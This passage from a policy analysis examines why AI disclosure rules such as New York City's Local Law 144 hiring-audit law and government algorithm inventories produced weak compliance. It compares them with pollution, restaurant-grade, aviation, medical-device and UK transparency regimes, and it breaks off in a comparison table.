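On the published figures, most audits showed no sign of a breach of the four-fifths rule, but missing data could change that result. Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.90. It also selects 60 of 400 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 400 were women, the women's selection rate would fall from 36 to 30 percent and their ratio to 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. That is an extreme assumption, but the published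 summary need not include the data to rule it out, because DCWP's rules only require it to state how many people were left out. Gerchick and colleagues found that, once they allowed for such gaps, the audited tools could often be in breach of the rule.

The result shows that the published figures are too incomplete to establish whether the tools discriminate. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others can repeat the analysis.

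### The complaint line

DCWP relied on complaints to find employers that broke the law. Columbia News Service quoted a spokesperson as saying that the city had received none. In June 2025 the commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the number of complaints was not significant. The state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published on 2 December 2025, counted two complaints from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

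The state auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general line for information and complaints, and posing as applicants with a problem about an automated hiring tool. DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance vendor's website, three of the 12 calls went to the right place, eight went to the state labour department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Twelve calls are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere between about 40 and 95 percent, but they show that the line did not work reliably.

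The city also kept poor records. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it had not logged most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and that its files often omitted the nature or outcome of a complaint. DCWP's website gave no specific instructions for filing complaints under this law. The two recorded complaints are therefore a minimum count.

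Bad routing explains only part of why the city recorded so few complaints. Even if the city lost three out of every four, the two it recorded would imply only about eight attempts in two years. Many applicants probably never received a notice, and the state auditors found that DCWP had done little outreach and had not looked into why there were so few complaints.

### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

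DCWP did check some employers without waiting for a complaint. It reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. According to Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that sells advice on such audits, these concerned the quality of the bias audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how the employer had posted the results.

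The 17 are possible breaches, and a single report can contain several, so they do not show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law.

The gap between one and 17 probably arose because one set of reviewers examined the reports more closely than the other. Anyone can see whether a website has an audit on it, but judging whether the auditor was independent, or whether the employer had good reason to use test data, requires comparing the report with the rules and sometimes asking the employer questions. DCWP had a written procedure for this, called the Enforcement Workbook, and could consult specialists at OTI, the city's technology office. DLA Piper reports that the agency used neither, and that the state auditors presumed the same of cases beyond the 32.

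Six months before the audit appeared, Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the Council that her agency, DCWP, was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination. She said the de Blasio administration had given it a novel law to enforce without new resources. DCWP had brought in OTI to advise on the rules, so it knew where to find technical help with enforcement.

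Some of the gap may also come from the standard of proof. The state auditors could list anything that looked wrong, while DCWP would have to defend a penalty if an employer contested it. The rules don't define terms such as "statistically significant", so an employer could reasonably dispute some of the 17, and nobody has tested how many would be upheld.

Both reviews covered only employers that had at least tried to comply. The 32 names came from publications by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, who had searched for employers with posted audits. The reviews could therefore find bad audits but not missing ones.

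The state auditors also looked for employers that had posted nothing. They searched recent EEOC cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, for companies that made or used hiring software and might fall under the city's law. DCWP did not follow such leads. It also did not track audit dates, so it could not tell when an employer's yearly audit had expired.

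Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have done more. *Null Compliance* says that the law does not give the agency power to investigate proactively. The state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The agency needs no special power to read a public website, as its own review of the 32 companies shows. The dispute over its powers matters for the harder task of finding out how an employer uses a score in its hiring process.

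### The agency's reply

DCWP told the state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give complainants clearer instructions, train staff, and track each complaint from intake to enforcement. It also agreed to consult OTI, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

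The agency declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find breaches without them. It said it might look at some of the possible breaches that the state auditors had identified, but it would not commit to investigating them all.

These refusals weaken DCWP's claim about non-compliance. The agency had little evidence of breaches mainly because it had not looked for them, and it rejected the recommendations most likely to uncover some. A shortage of resources justifies some of the refusals better than others. Searching for unposted audits would probably take a lot of work, since Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding posted ones. Following up 17 possible breaches in documents the agency already had would take much less.

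Mayuga testified that the agency took an "education-first approach", holding roundtables for auditors, business groups and civil rights advocates, and sending notices to community organisations and other agencies. The state auditors reviewed the same two years and called the outreach minimal. Both descriptions could be fair if the agency spoke mainly to organisations and seldom to applicants.

### Enforcement in 2026

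Soon after the audit, Mayor Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, to lead DCWP. He also gave the agency more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a much more aggressive agency with a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. The agency's priorities include personalised pricing, hidden fees, hard-to-cancel subscriptions and algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

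Levine set out the administration's AI strategy in a speech at the start of October and spoke at a Council hearing on AI the following week. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that he stressed enforcing existing laws, which include Local Law 144.

Even so, a search of news coverage, law firms' alerts and accounts of the comptroller's audit up to early December 2026 found no fines under the law. The search may have missed some, since DCWP can settle a case without publicity. Timko and Schmidt write that enforcement actions had been rare up to mid-2025 but do not describe them. There is no public account of whether DCWP has fixed the complaint line or begun to track audit dates. In January, DLA Piper predicted stricter enforcement, and WilmerHale made a similar prediction in November. Both firms sell advice to the companies concerned,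 so their predictions are weaker evidence than a penalty would be.

The Council has shown more interest in studying the law than in rewriting it. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1003* (2024) would have created a working group in the city's Commission on Human Rights to review enforcement of Local Law 144 and recommend passing criteria for AI hiring tools, but the bill lapsed at the end of the session. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. The Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the Council created in 2025, deals with the city's own software, not private employers.

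In May 2026, Julie Won, a council member from Queens, introduced the bill that comes closest to addressing the problems the state auditors found. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), it would set up an office of AI oversight inside DCWP, with an online complaint portal and a director who could recommend enforcement. Hoodline links the bill to the comptroller's audit and reports that it would cover hiring. But the official summary refers only to breaches of "consumer protection laws", and the hiring law protects job applicants, who may not count as consumers. The bill was still in committee in June.

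If it passes and covers hiring, a complaint would no longer depend on a 311 operator knowing which agency to call. Applicants would still have no reason to open the portal until they found out that a tool had scored them.

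## Why compliance stayed weak

New York received almost no complaints about hiring software, probably in part because applicants did not know that it had scored them. That cannot explain why government agencies also left gaps in the lists of their own software. The record suggests at least seven explanations:

- regulated bodies decide for themselves what the rule covers;
- outsiders have no independent way to find out which systems exist;
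- disclosure exposes an organisation to lawsuits and criticism, while silence costs little;
- the people responsible lack money, staff or information from vendors;
- nobody uses the information, so nobody misses it;
- organisations produce the forms of compliance without the substance;
- legislators settled for disclosure because they could not agree on anything stronger.

In all three cases, organizations decide for themselves whether the rules cover them, and outside checks are rare. These two causes explain the most, while the other five account for narrower kinds of failure. The regimes differ enough to test these explanations, since only the hiring law carries fines and only public agencies have to open their records to government auditors.

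| Regime | Who decides coverage | Who can check | Penalty | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City task force, 2018–19 | City officials | Nobody; members could not demand information | None | No list; members examined four systems |
| New York City's yearly list, since 2020 | Each agency, under the city technology office's test | The state comptroller, occasionally | None | 86 tools for 2025; inventory still incomplete |
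| Federal inventories, since 2020 | Each agency | GAO and inspectors general, who can only recommend | No fine; agencies must stop using high-impact tools that lack safeguards | 3,611 uses for 2025; 15 of the first 20 inventories audited were incomplete or inaccurate |
| Local Law 144, enforced since 2023 | Each employer | DCWP, mostly after a complaint | Up to $500, then up to $1,500 a day | Audits from 18 of 391 employers; no known fines |

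### Deciding for oneself what counts

The best evidence that scope discretion reduced disclosure comes from employers that put their bias audits aside after DCWP issued its final rule. Fleischer-Black reported in September 2023 that several clients of Paul White, an auditor of workforce practices, had done so, explaining that people were involved enough in their hiring decisions to keep them outside the law. Presumably their software had not changed, so the wording of the rule probably made the difference. White is only one auditor, but *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, similarly found that the definition of a covered tool had become so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt.

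Many of those companies may be right that they are exempt. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, written by a law firm that represents employers, advises that a company can properly treat itself as exempt if human managers play the predominant role. But others may be wrong, because recruiters often never read the lowest-ranked applications, as one lawyer told Fleischer-Black. Another lawyer said that if software discards all but 30 resumes, the employer has arguably relied solely on the software to reject the rest, which would bring the tool within the law. The rule does not specify how many applications software may discard before the law applies.

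According to Fleischer-Black, some employers may also have interpreted "publish" to mean that they owed the audit summary only to active candidates. That reading is hard to defend, because the statute requires the summary to be publicly available on the employer's website.

Discretion can also lead to longer lists. City agencies listed automatic captions, and two federal agencies listed software that they later decided was not AI. Listing a harmless tool had few consequences for them. Once a high-impact label meant testing and monitoring, federal agencies had a stronger reason to choose the lower-risk label, and several relabelled uses around the 2026 deadline.

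Agencies' discretion over which projects to list also cannot explain why some entries were incomplete. When an agency listed a project in a federal inventory but left out its stage of development, it had already accepted that the project belonged there.

*Null Compliance* proposes removing most of employers' discretion by tying the law to a tool's purpose. Any software that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, no matter how the employer said it used the result. But this would burden employers that barely look at the score, and it would remove one benefit of the present rule, which gives employers a reason to rely less on software.

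### What an outsider can find out

To make a useful complaint under Local Law 144, an applicant has to know that a tool scored them and that the employer gave the score enough weight for the law to apply. The employer's notice is supposed to reveal the tool, so an employer that skips both the audit and the notice also withholds the evidence that would prompt a complaint. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) lets a candidate ask in writing what type of data the tool uses and where it comes from, and gives the employer 30 days to answer, but only a candidate who already suspects a tool was used would think to ask.

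Responsibility is also split between authorities. *Null Compliance* points out that DCWP demands information about discrimination, while the federal EEOC has the power to pursue discrimination. The EEOC would normally need a discrimination complaint before it could see how a particular tool treats different groups. DCWP can see the published audits but does not enforce anti-discrimination law.

Public agencies are easier to check than private employers, and audits have found omissions in their reporting. State auditors found unreported lesson-planning software in New York's schools, GAO found gaps in the tax agency's internal list, and an inspector general found 66 uses missing from the Department of Homeland Security's public list. Auditors tend to look where they expect problems, so these cases do not show how common omissions are. But they make it likely that private employers, whose records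 no auditor inspects, have omissions too.

Better detection of faults would help only if someone had the power and the will to act on them. In December 2023 GAO told 15 agencies to complete or correct their inventories. Four departments (Agriculture, Commerce, Energy and Interior) gave completion dates between September and December 2024. Two others, Labor and Health and Human Services, had not told GAO of any progress by July 2024. State auditors identified 17 possible breaches in audits that DCWP had already reviewed, but DCWP would not commit to investigating all of them.

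### What silence costs

For a private employer, the cost of silence depends on the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it. If an employer uses one covered tool for a year without posting its audit, the statute's daily penalties add up to a maximum of:

$500 + (364 × $1,500) = $546,500

(*Null Compliance* gives $547,500 because it counts every day at $1,500.) Suppose the chance that the city penalises this employer is one in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. The expected cost is then:

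0.001 × $546,500 = $546.50

Doubling the fine would raise the expected cost to $1,093, while raising the chance of enforcement to one in 20 would raise it to about $27,300. Matching that through fines alone would require a yearly maximum of more than $27 million. Detection is therefore the weak point, since a fine of half a million dollars is already large but the chance of paying it could rise a lot.

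Each missing notice raises the maximum penalty. If the same employer also failed to notify 1,000 candidates, it could owe another $1.5 million, and the expected cost would rise to about $2,050. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the city would count penalties per candidate or per audit.

The chance of being fined is unknown, but employers had little reason to think it was high. There is no public record of a fine. The 32 companies that DCWP reviewed had all posted audits, so posting an audit made a review more likely.

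An employer with a poor result also has to consider lawsuits. Fleischer-Black reports that companies told their lawyers they worried about litigators exploiting published figures. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes its audit in good faith. If publication raised the chance of a $365,000 settlement, the amount iTutorGroup paid, by one percentage point, it would add $3,650 to the employer's expected costs, almost seven times the expected fine for silence in the first calculation. An employer can reduce both risks by choosing what *Null Compliance* calls deliberate ignorance and never commissioning an audit, since it then has no damaging figures to withhold.

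Some employers did not behave as the calculation suggests. The insurer The Hartford published several ratios below the four-fifths benchmark, one as low as 0.33, and the food company Frito-Lay published ratios of 0.62 and 0.65. The Hartford's figures came from two jobs with about 140 applications each, and according to its audit, such small samples could make the ratios meaningless. Columbia News Service found that other employers had stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Reputation, habit and a preference for obeying the law evidently also matter to some companies.

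Public agencies faced no fines, so fines cannot explain their record. Federal agencies published thousands of entries even though they would not have been fined for publishing none. Officials had other reasons to withhold information, such as fear of criticism or of helping people evade the police, but it is hard to see what an agency gained by leaving out a project's stage of development.

### Too few people and too little information

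Many of those blanks probably came from poor organisation. GAO found that the White House science office had not told agencies which of them had to carry out certain AI requirements. OMB had not given agencies a template for the plans it expected. Of the 23 agencies GAO examined, ten had met every AI requirement that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

DCWP received no new money to enforce the law, and Mayuga, then its commissioner, described the law's subject as still "outside the scope of the agency". The city also has no central collection of the audits.

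The people who must disclose often depend on vendors. New York made employers responsible for the audits mainly because software developers are often based outside the city's jurisdiction, according to Groves and colleagues. Employers therefore have to publish audits of products they did not build, using data the vendor may hold. Federal agencies have a similar difficulty when a vendor adds AI to software they already use.

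Workload alone does not explain the gaps. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the risk-management fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, while NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency each had only one such use and did not complete its safeguards. The veterans' department is much larger and may have had more staff for the work, so the comparison does not rule out staff shortages as a cause.

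*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research on companies, warns that compliance can turn into paperwork if regulators ignore organisations' capacity to do the work. It recommends less exhaustive reporting and more accountability for the people who make product decisions. DCWP now has more money and staff, so it will be easier to tell whether capacity was the main obstacle. If it was, the agency should soon be finding breaches without waiting for complaints.

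### Readers without power

Job applicants could rarely find the audits or make sense of them, so few people would object if an employer removed its audit. The city's audit law therefore lacked the public pressure that was supposed to make it work.

A shortage of readers cannot explain the city's earlier refusal to produce a list of its own algorithms, because many people wanted the information. Richardson describes letters from advocates and researchers, questions from council members, and a March 2019 request from the city comptroller for details of eight types of system. Tenants whose landlord planned to install facial recognition spoke at a public forum. Nobody who asked for the list could compel the city to produce it.

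Federal inventories have had a few regular readers, mainly journalists and advocacy groups. These readers noticed when Customs and Border Protection erased its answers, but they could not make the agency restore them. Without some authority behind them, readers may only be able to expose omissions.

### Compliance on paper

Social scientists had described organisations that comply mainly in form long before anyone regulated hiring algorithms. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to American civil rights law. Her 1992 article, as summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, started from the fact that the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers had to decide for themselves what the word meant and how to measure their compliance. According to the abstract of her research grant on Grantome, they created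 internal offices and procedures that symbolised attention to the law. Her book *Working Law* (2016) extended the argument to courts and includes a chapter on legal deference to symbolic compliance.

Edelman used the term legal endogeneity for this process, in which the organisations a law regulates help determine what it means. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work in companies, finds the same process in AI policy. It also describes Ari Waldman's research on privacy law, which shows that when a statute lacks specific requirements, regulators may first treat a company's policies and procedures as evidence of compliance and later accept them as compliance itself. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as audits spread through public life, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's records and control systems rather than the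 quality of its work, and their reports gave reassurance that the work might not deserve.

DCWP's review of the 32 companies fits these accounts. The agency found far fewer problems than state auditors did in the same audits, so it may have been satisfied as long as a document existed. Publicity about the law also overstated what the audits could show. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage saying that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". Employers and vendors also presented the audits as fuller evaluations than the set of ratios the law requires.

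Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance is less useful for explaining the employers that posted nothing. It would predict many audits of little value, but New York got few audits of any kind. One possible explanation is that employers use a recruiter's review as the symbol of compliance instead. An employer can avoid the audit by having a recruiter look at each score, even if the recruiter nearly always follows it. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

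There is also little evidence about what changed inside companies. The 2026 review of industry practice defines symbolic compliance as formal structures that satisfy regulators without materially changing practices or risks. A researcher would need to know how employers used their tools before and after the law to apply that label with confidence. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law's most likely benefit is internal, because employers must measure their tools, discuss what the tools do and consider whether they need them. If that is happening, the published audits understate the law's effect.

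### What legislators could agree on

Disclosure mandates appeal to legislators even when they expect little from them. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) point out that disclosure costs the government almost nothing and appears to place the burden on the stronger party. It also seems easy, since it asks only for more communication between people who are already dealing with each other. Businesses rarely fight it hard because they prefer it to stricter rules. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to disclose their terms, by 92 votes to none.

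New York's history only partly fits this account. In 2017 disclosure was the strong requirement, and the Council dropped it in favor of a task force.

The hiring law is closer to the pattern Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, because it makes employers publish ratios without setting a minimum. Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for the narrow definition that followed. The published drafts only partly support this, because the three narrow tests came before the public comments. In the last round of 46 comments, Groves and colleagues counted 13 from civil society organisations, seven from software developers and six from employment law firms, while labour unions were poorly represented. These counts don't show who influenced the first draft.

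Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warn that disclosure can drive out better regulation. The federal inventories are a counterexample. They began as plain lists, and having those lists in place made it easier for OMB to add testing and monitoring duties later.

### Other readings of the record

Compliance with the hiring law may have been better than it looked, because the law's definition covered very few tools. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, nearly all of which use applicant tracking software. Full compliance would mean that the law covered only about one in 50 of the companies using this software, which is possible under so narrow a definition. The auditing firm BABL AI had told DCWP much the same.

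But the auditors described clients that withheld audits of covered tools, which suggests that at least some of the silence was unlawful. The argument hardly applies to public agencies, since government auditors have named specific tools that were missing. And if Local Law 144 does cover only one company in 50, employers may be obeying it while it leaves most applicants scored by software unprotected.

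It may also be too early to judge, since new rules often produce confusion, and federal inventories did improve after 2022, once agencies had more practice and somewhat clearer instructions. But New York City has had more time. Its task force reported in 2019, and by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the state auditors' 2023 recommendations, according to City & State New York (2026). The city's hiring law had been in force for two years when the state auditors' review period ended, and they called its enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper reports. Time alone is unlikely to improve enforcement that depends on complaints from people who cannot see the tools.

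Thin disclosure was still useful to specialists. GAO could check the tax agency's inventory because there was one, and Gerchick and colleagues built a public dataset from 116 audits that few applicants had seen. These benefits are a reason to keep the lists and audits, but the missing entries are still a failure.

### The general case against disclosure

New York's results are consistent with the conclusions of a 2010 paper by Ben-Shahar and Schneider. They searched the statutes of three states, found several hundred disclosure mandates, and reviewed research on whether such rules work in fields such as lending and medicine. They concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails and that the failure is inherent in the method. Disclosure works only if lawmakers, disclosers and recipients each do their part in a long series of steps. If a rule needed six independent steps and each succeeded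 80% of the time, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time.

Two of their arguments fit Local Law 144 closely. The first is that a general standard gives little guidance to the people who must follow it, while an exact list requires lawmakers to know in advance which facts will matter. New York's law has both weaknesses. Its test for which tools it covers is vague, and its audit formula for scoring tools only compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The second is that every disclosure competes with all the others for a reader's time. The student searchers ran into this problem when they had to distinguish bias audits from other reports on employers' websites.

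*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2014) goes further, claiming that no reform can rescue disclosure and that it sometimes leaves people worse off. The book also argues that supporters answer every failure by asking for better disclosure, so no result ever counts against the idea. The same objection could be made to proposals to repair New York's law with clearer audits. Legislators could answer it by deciding in advance what result would lead them to repeal the law or replace it with a minimum standard for the tools.

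In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider asked policymakers to decide which problems really need regulation and what kind would help. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replied that they "overreach" and ignore many situations in which disclosure often seems to work. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Ryan Bubb took a middle position. The review's subtitle describes the best design for disclosure as still to be determined.

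That argument also concerns rules that give a standard set of facts to a person who has to make a choice. The hiring law is such a rule, but the government inventories are not. The people who use the inventories are mostly auditors, journalists and officials, who can compare thousands of entries and return the following year, so information overload is a much smaller problem. Even the hiring audits proved more useful to researchers than to applicants. One central collection of the audits would serve researchers and regulators better than documents scattered across employers' websites.

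## When disclosure rules work, and what this predicts for frontier AI

Supporters of disclosure have long cited two American programs as successes, the national inventory of toxic pollution and the hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Both produce far more information than New York's hiring law does, but it is less clear that either made people safer. The reasons for that doubt help us judge what the new laws on frontier AI can achieve.

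### Pollution reports and measured air

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, factories must tell the EPA how much of each listed chemical they released, and the agency publishes the figures for each plant. The law does not limit releases. It covers any plant in a listed industry that has at least ten full-time employees and handles more than a set weight of a listed chemical. A manager can get the weight wrong, but can't avoid reporting by describing the plant differently, the way a New York employer can avoid its disclosure rule by describing its hiring process differently.

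Almost 21,000 facilities reported for 2010, and their total reported releases were 30 percent lower than in 2001, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*. But companies estimate many of these figures themselves, sometimes far too low, and the inventory omits whole categories of industry.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, tested whether the declines were real by comparing the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA monitoring stations. When reported emissions fell sharply, the monitors did not always show a similar drop. They also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of measurements, about 30 percent of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9, a pattern known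 as Benford's law. If the monitor readings for a chemical follow a pattern of this kind, accurate reports should follow it too. The companies' reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not.

A mismatch between monitor readings and the reports shows that some of the celebrated decline may exist only in the reports. It does not prove that a particular plant misreported, because a monitor picks up pollution from every nearby source, including traffic and firms too small to report. Nobody could have discovered the mismatch without the monitors, and New York's hiring audits have no equivalent check.

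The EPA also checks reports without waiting for complaints. According to *TRI Data Quality*, EPA staff call the facilities whose reports changed most since the previous year, and may call those that report little or no air pollution from chemicals that evaporate easily. DCWP could have similarly tracked the dates on published audits.

Missing reports are easier to investigate too. In 1996, John Brehm and James Hamilton described how Minnesota officials searched for companies that had failed to file. The officials found many, but these tended to be smaller polluters, so adding them barely changed the totals. In New York, nobody knows whether the employers that posted no audit are light or heavy users of hiring software.

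### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their health inspection in 1998. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and concluded in 2003 that grading had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent. Many governments changed their policies partly because of this result, and it persuaded even critics of disclosure that a simple grade could work.

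Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and two colleagues later retested the finding in *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, using more than five times as much hospital data, and the effect disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so illness was unusually high beforehand and fell when the outbreak ended. The same method showed a similar improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. As a hypothetical example, if a county normally has 100 cases and an outbreak raises this to 125, the return to normal is a 20 percent fall that no policy caused.

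Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, had already found problems with the grades. He studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, concentrating on San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. New York's inspectors were inconsistent, and a good score there did not predict how clean the restaurant would be later. Ho found no discernible fall in food poisoning after New York introduced letter grades in 2010. He also found that inspectors were spending time on grade disputes instead of more serious health hazards. Any regulator with few staff should expect the same problem when a published grade matters to a business.

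Disclosure can still change what people do when they see it while making a choice. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review website Yelp to show hygiene scores beside restaurant listings. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that customers' purchase intentions fell by 12 percent for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by another 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to earn a second. The study measured intentions and inspection results, but not illness.

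In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil draw on cases like these to argue that disclosure works only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the organisations that disclose it. Diners see a restaurant's grade while choosing where to eat. An owner who notices that a poor grade is keeping customers away has a reason to clean the kitchen and earn a better one. Local Law 144 fails with both groups, since applicants rarely find the audits and employers rarely lose applicants over them.

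Ho's evidence complicates this, because a grade can be posted on every restaurant door in a city and still be a poor measure of cleanliness. Getting people to look at information does not ensure that the information is useful.

### Pilots and device makers

Incident reports serve investigators more than consumers, and two American systems show how much depends on what happens to the person who reports.

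In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport. Weeks earlier another airline's crew had almost made the same mistake, but their warning had not reached the rest of the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

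A pilot, controller or mechanic who files a report with NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA later finds that they broke a rule unintentionally. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, or people whom the FAA has found in violation in the past five years. NASA removes the names, returns a slip that proves the person filed, and publishes the lessons in a newsletter and a searchable database. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that many people will describe their own mistakes when doing so protects them. The total doesn't measure how often errors happen, because filing is voluntary and people who fear a penalty have the most reason to file.

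Medical device makers have almost the opposite incentive. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days about malfunctions that could injure someone, and the agency uses the reports to decide whether to issue warnings or pursue recalls, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). A company that reports promptly may therefore speed up a recall of its own product.

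Alexander Everhart and colleagues checked the dates on about 4.4 million of these reports, filed between September 2019 and December 2022. Most arrived on time, but 9.1 percent arrived after more than 180 days, and a small number of manufacturers sent most of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Nearly 30 percent were either late or impossible to check because their dates were missing or invalid, according to Mary Ellen Schneider's *Study* (2025), an article for regulatory professionals.

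The study could only measure events that companies eventually reported, and older evidence suggests that many never were. In 1986 GAO found that hospitals had reported less than 1 percent of their device problems to the FDA and were less likely to report the more serious ones. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, so that figure can't be used to estimate the present rate. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial in which researchers recommended that regulators look for device failures in routine health records instead of relying on reports. Those records would provide evidence independent of the reports, as air monitors did for the pollution inventory.

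The two systems differ in more than their incentives. NASA collects voluntary reports from individuals, while the FDA collects compulsory ones mainly from companies. Aviation also has separate mandatory rules for accidents, and airliner crashes are hard to hide. The comparison supports protecting individuals who report near misses, but it doesn't show that regulators should offer companies immunity for harm they have caused.

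### Britain's register of algorithms

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is the closest foreign counterpart to New York's yearly list. Public bodies use its template to publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools. The government introduced it in November 2021. A tool qualifies if it has a significant influence on decisions with public effect or interacts directly with the public. Filing was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it mandatory for central departments.

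By May 2025 the register had 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Voluntary reporting had therefore produced only about six records in the first two and a half years.

The mandate did not take effect at once either. Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, counted only 33 records in January 2025 and warned in *Use of AI in government* (2025) that slow progress on transparency and standards was jeopardising public trust. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records. Her team had to follow up with departments. The total had reached 125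 by April 2026, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated independent collection, has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

The government also tied funding to disclosure. The ATRS is a policy, not a law, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it, but a team that requests a budget for a covered tool must promise to publish a record before it receives the money. A minister explained this to Parliament in February 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The sanction is clever and takes little effort to apply, because finance officials already know about the tool. However, it reaches only teams that ask for money, and somebody still has to check that they publish.

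Departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every covered tool they had identified by that March. The target excluded the departments' associated public bodies and any tool identified after March, and the departments drew up the lists themselves. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* is therefore too generous in saying that meeting the target gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. Two months after the deadline, the minister told Parliament that the government had no single mechanism for tallying its AI tools. No public body has more than six records in the Tesseract collection, not even the department that runs the benefits system. New York's health department alone listed 17 tools, though under a different test, and an outsider cannot tell whether British departments use fewer tools or found fewer.

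Other countries have had similar trouble. Australia has required many federal bodies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but researchers found that many of the statements were hard for an ordinary person to find and uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), which examines European registers, cites a comparison of five jurisdictions that found no country with legally enforceable and comprehensive disclosure standards for public-sector AI.

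### What separates the better records

Five conditions distinguish the rules that produced fuller and more reliable information from those that did not. The table shows how the comparison regimes meet four of them. The fifth is protection for the person who reports.

| Regime | What decides coverage | Independent check | Who acts on the information | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Staff numbers, industry and weight of chemicals | EPA queries; air monitors | Regulators, journalists, local residents | Fines |
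| Restaurant grades | Running a restaurant | Health inspectors | Diners and owners | A missing grade is visible at the door |
| Aviation reports to NASA | The individual chooses to file | NASA analysts review reports | NASA, the FAA and airlines | Loss of protection from penalties |
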